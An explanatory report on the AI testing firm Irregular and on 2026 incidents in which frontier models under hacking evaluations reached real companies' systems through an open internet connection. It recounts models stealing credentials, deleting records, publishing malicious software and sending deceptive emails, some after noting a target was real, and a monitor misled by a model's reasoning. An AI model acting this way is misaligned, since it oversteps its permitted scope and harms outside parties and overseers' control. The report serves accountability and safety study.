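In the February 2025 talk in Paris, Lahav and Nevo listed projects that experts had repeatedly named as priorities in interviews. One was to set red lines for offensive cyber abilities, so that developers would know when to activate their safeguards. Lahav said there was still "a huge debate" about where the lines should be, and that testing of models was increasing but remained insufficient.

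On 28 April 2025, Lahav spoke at a meeting of the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels, with participants from more than 50 organisations. Irregular (2025) says the cybersecurity session was about building the technical capacity to assess what frontier models could do in an attack. The talk is therefore evidence that he wanted better measurement. Irregular's announcement does not mention red lines, so it is not evidence that he repeated his call for agreed limits.

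Individual companies, such as Google DeepMind in its safety policy, have set their own thresholds, and each decides how to test for them. As of early December 2026, developers and governments do not appear to have agreed on a common red line. Lahav's example of extreme harm, an attack on several parts of a country's infrastructure at once, would be an easy red line to understand, but nobody can safely test a model against it directly. Any usable version would have to rely on simulated attacks and a judgement about how well they predict real ones.

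## Outside testers for AI companies: Lahav's case and the 2026 incidents

Lahav argues that AI developers need outside help running the simulated attacks on which any such red line would depend. Part of his argument is historical. He told Sequoia Capital that security once mainly meant guarding physical property, because most economic activity was physical, and that it changed when computers and the internet moved much of that activity online. By the same logic, companies will need new kinds of protection if AI agents take over a large share of the work.

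According to TBPN Digest's *Irregular emerges from stealth as an AI security company* (2025), Lahav's company presented itself in September 2025 as a supplier of defences for AI agents and the businesses that use them, which AI developers would not build themselves. Anthropic has built some such defences, including a filter in its programming tool Claude Code that blocks dangerous actions by agents. But a developer has less reason to protect a business from its rivals' agents. An outside firm can also run the same test on several developers' models and warn all of them about a problem it finds with one.

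AI developers give their own reasons for hiring outside testers. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied test environments than it could build alone. OpenAI (2026) said that independent testing helps it understand risks before release. Developers have few testers to choose from. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* names only two organisations besides the startup that can run advanced hacking tests on AI models, METR and Apollo Research.

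Irregular's independence is open to question, because most of its revenue comes from the developers whose models it examines. It could lose a large customer over a harsh result. Its founders told CTech that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally signed their contract. The work is also hurried, because Irregular usually has only two or three days for an evaluation. The 2026 incidents concern a more basic duty than impartiality, which is to keep the models it tests away from other people's computers. They do not show Irregular softening a result to please a customer.

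### What the models reached

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own past tests for anything similar and stopped all its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had found three cases, which it made public on 30 July. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, all in environments built by Irregular.

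Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where they could look for the flag. The internet connection was in fact open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. They also ran without the filters that normally block hacking, because the aim was to measure their full ability.

The other disclosures came out over seven weeks. OpenAI published its account on 4 August. The next day, Meta confirmed a case it had learned of from Irregular, Calcalist reported. Anthropic found a fourth case later in August, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

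| Model | When in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version (Anthropic) | January | Broke into outside organisations' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April to July | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records, over four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | April to July | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database |
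| Internal research model (Anthropic) | April to July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Broke into three companies' systems |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Early July | Accessed information and changed a website's database |
| Unnamed model (OpenAI) | By late July | Broke into a website and used credentials to operate it |

In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the model had first failed to reach its intended target inside the environment, so a faulty exercise may have led it to look elsewhere. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised this possibility in an August letter to Meta, asking whether the company knew that its model's task could be solved as designed. The office also requested the model's full instructions and transcripts.

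The models responded differently to signs that a target was real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. This may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the repeats when Anthropic restarted it from various points in the same run. Sabin reported that Gemini also stopped when it realised that it had reached real companies, but a single run is equally weak evidence of what Gemini would usually do. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

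### Competing explanations

At first Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was simulated. In September it withdrew much of that defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Anthropic had tested the claim by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the incident and editing what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept going, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system.

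Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish the task. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the rates might differ on real systems.

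Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, called the company's statement more candid than most, but objected to terms such as "motivated reasoning" and "willing", which suggest that a model has intentions. Their objection doesn't invalidate the experiments, because the experiments measured what the model did when the evidence changed.

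Irregular gave a narrower explanation in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August. It said all the public disclosures referred to "the same underlying issue", which came from a single test scenario. In that scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name and, through "human oversight", missed that it matched a real web domain.

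That explains some of the cases, including OpenAI's and the one involving Opus 4.7. However, Anthropic said that its first three cases each used a different fictional scenario, and a shared name played no part in the malicious software or in the research model's attack. All the cases involved the open connection, so closing it would have prevented every break-in, while a better check on names would have prevented only some.

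Irregular also argued that the incident showed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about the models' hacking ability but not about their behaviour, since only some of them stopped.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports criticism of the post from several security experts. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He also noted that Irregular gave three different reasons for the clash of names: its staff made a mistake, the real domain was obscure, and new domains keep appearing. Rechecking names before each run, one of the remedies Irregular proposed, would solve only the last of these. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security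 company, called the post "full of excuses".

The post says that the affected outsiders were notified, so The Record's criticism that Irregular had not said whether it notified them does not hold up. The complaint that outsiders could not check the account is stronger, because Irregular did not say how many incidents there were, when they happened, or who was responsible for each fix.

Lahav gave his own explanation at a Bloomberg conference in London on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, which summarised Bloomberg's report, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that Irregular had corrected this the same day, and that time pressure had contributed. He stated the main cause more directly than the August post had. "The same day" can only mean the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the earliest known break-in was in January and Anthropic did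 not alert Irregular until 27 July. A deadline of two or three days might explain one badly configured test, but it is a weak explanation for a fault that went unnoticed for six months.

The developers share some of the responsibility. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said it was approaching the fixes as if the fault were its own. Either company could have cleared up the misunderstanding by asking about internet access. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that tests of this kind typically had internet access.

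### Could anyone have noticed sooner?

Irregular's main defence is that the bad runs were very hard to find. It said they made up fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and that the trouble usually began after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of suspicious activity because the models had been told to hack.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose someone had read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts, picked at random. Each of the six bad runs would have had a 99.3% chance of being left out, so the reader would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.993^6). The reader would have needed about 15,400 transcripts for a 50% chance, and each of the bad runs lasted roughly 10 hours or more.

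Reading transcripts at random is a poor method, though. For its later search, Anthropic first used a program to look for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This cut 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. But even one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

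None of this excuses the companies' failure to notice the open connection, which they could have found without reading any transcripts. Before the tests began, an engineer could have tried to load a public website from inside the environment. Anthropic listed this kind of check among the measures that both companies had missed. According to Globes, experts quoted by CNBC also said that monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the tests. Any traffic from a supposedly closed network to the outside is a warning sign, even when the tests involve hacking inside that network.

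The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noticed its incident sooner, although monitoring was harder because it had deliberately given the models internet access. Its evaluation began on 25 July. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. By then, Mythos 5 had planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The institute said its investigation had found no harm.

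Its public report was also more specific than Irregular's. It included the models' names, a count of 19 events, the times of detection and a promise of an independent review. The case also casts doubt on one of Anthropic's suggested remedies. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had listed the systems that were off limits. The institute's instructions listed permitted networks and several forbidden systems, yet models still went beyond those limits. However, the instructions did not explain how the models could use the internet, and the institute thought this might have contributed.

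### Changes to the tests

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It then cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also promised to document each test's setup with the customer, review more model activity by hand and create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Omer Nevo said in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that more research was needed on tools to prevent damage.

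Irregular's customers made changes too. Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without hacking safeguards. It also added to its own tests an exercise that has no permitted solution. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope and isolation of outside tests and the conditions for stopping them.

Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR to independently investigate all four of its cases. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. The investigation could test Anthropic's conclusions about its models, but it does not cover the cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

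Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but as of 3 November it had announced no publication date. The paper is supposed to address whether models should have internet access during tests. Irregular argues that they sometimes should, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline during testing was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the rival testing firm Gray Swan, thought the field probably needed new best practices.

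Irregular has a reasonable case for deliberate, supervised internet access, but it doesn't justify the 2026 incidents, in which the models were supposed to be offline. Supervised access would also be hard to design. A tester could limit connections to a short list of useful sites, but the list would probably include PyPI, the public library of Python software where Mythos 5 published its malicious package. The tester would have to let models download from such sites but not upload to them.

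### Loyalty to customers

Irregular's handling of the disclosures lends some support to the worry about its independence. A spokesperson told Sabin that Irregular notified all the affected developers in late July. When The Record asked in early August whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, Irregular declined to say. On 14 August it wrote that it had timed its post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until five weeks later. Confidentiality agreements may have left Irregular little choice, but the public learned of each case when the customer was ready to disclose it.

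Sharing one tester also exposed four developers to the same mistake, which The Next Web (2026) called "a single point of failure". But it meant that Irregular could alert the others within days once Anthropic had found the problem.

Before Google's disclosure, Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger. He said clients wanted Irregular to lead joint research on how to run such tests in future. Their loyalty suggests they still find Irregular's work useful, but it does not show the company is independent of them.
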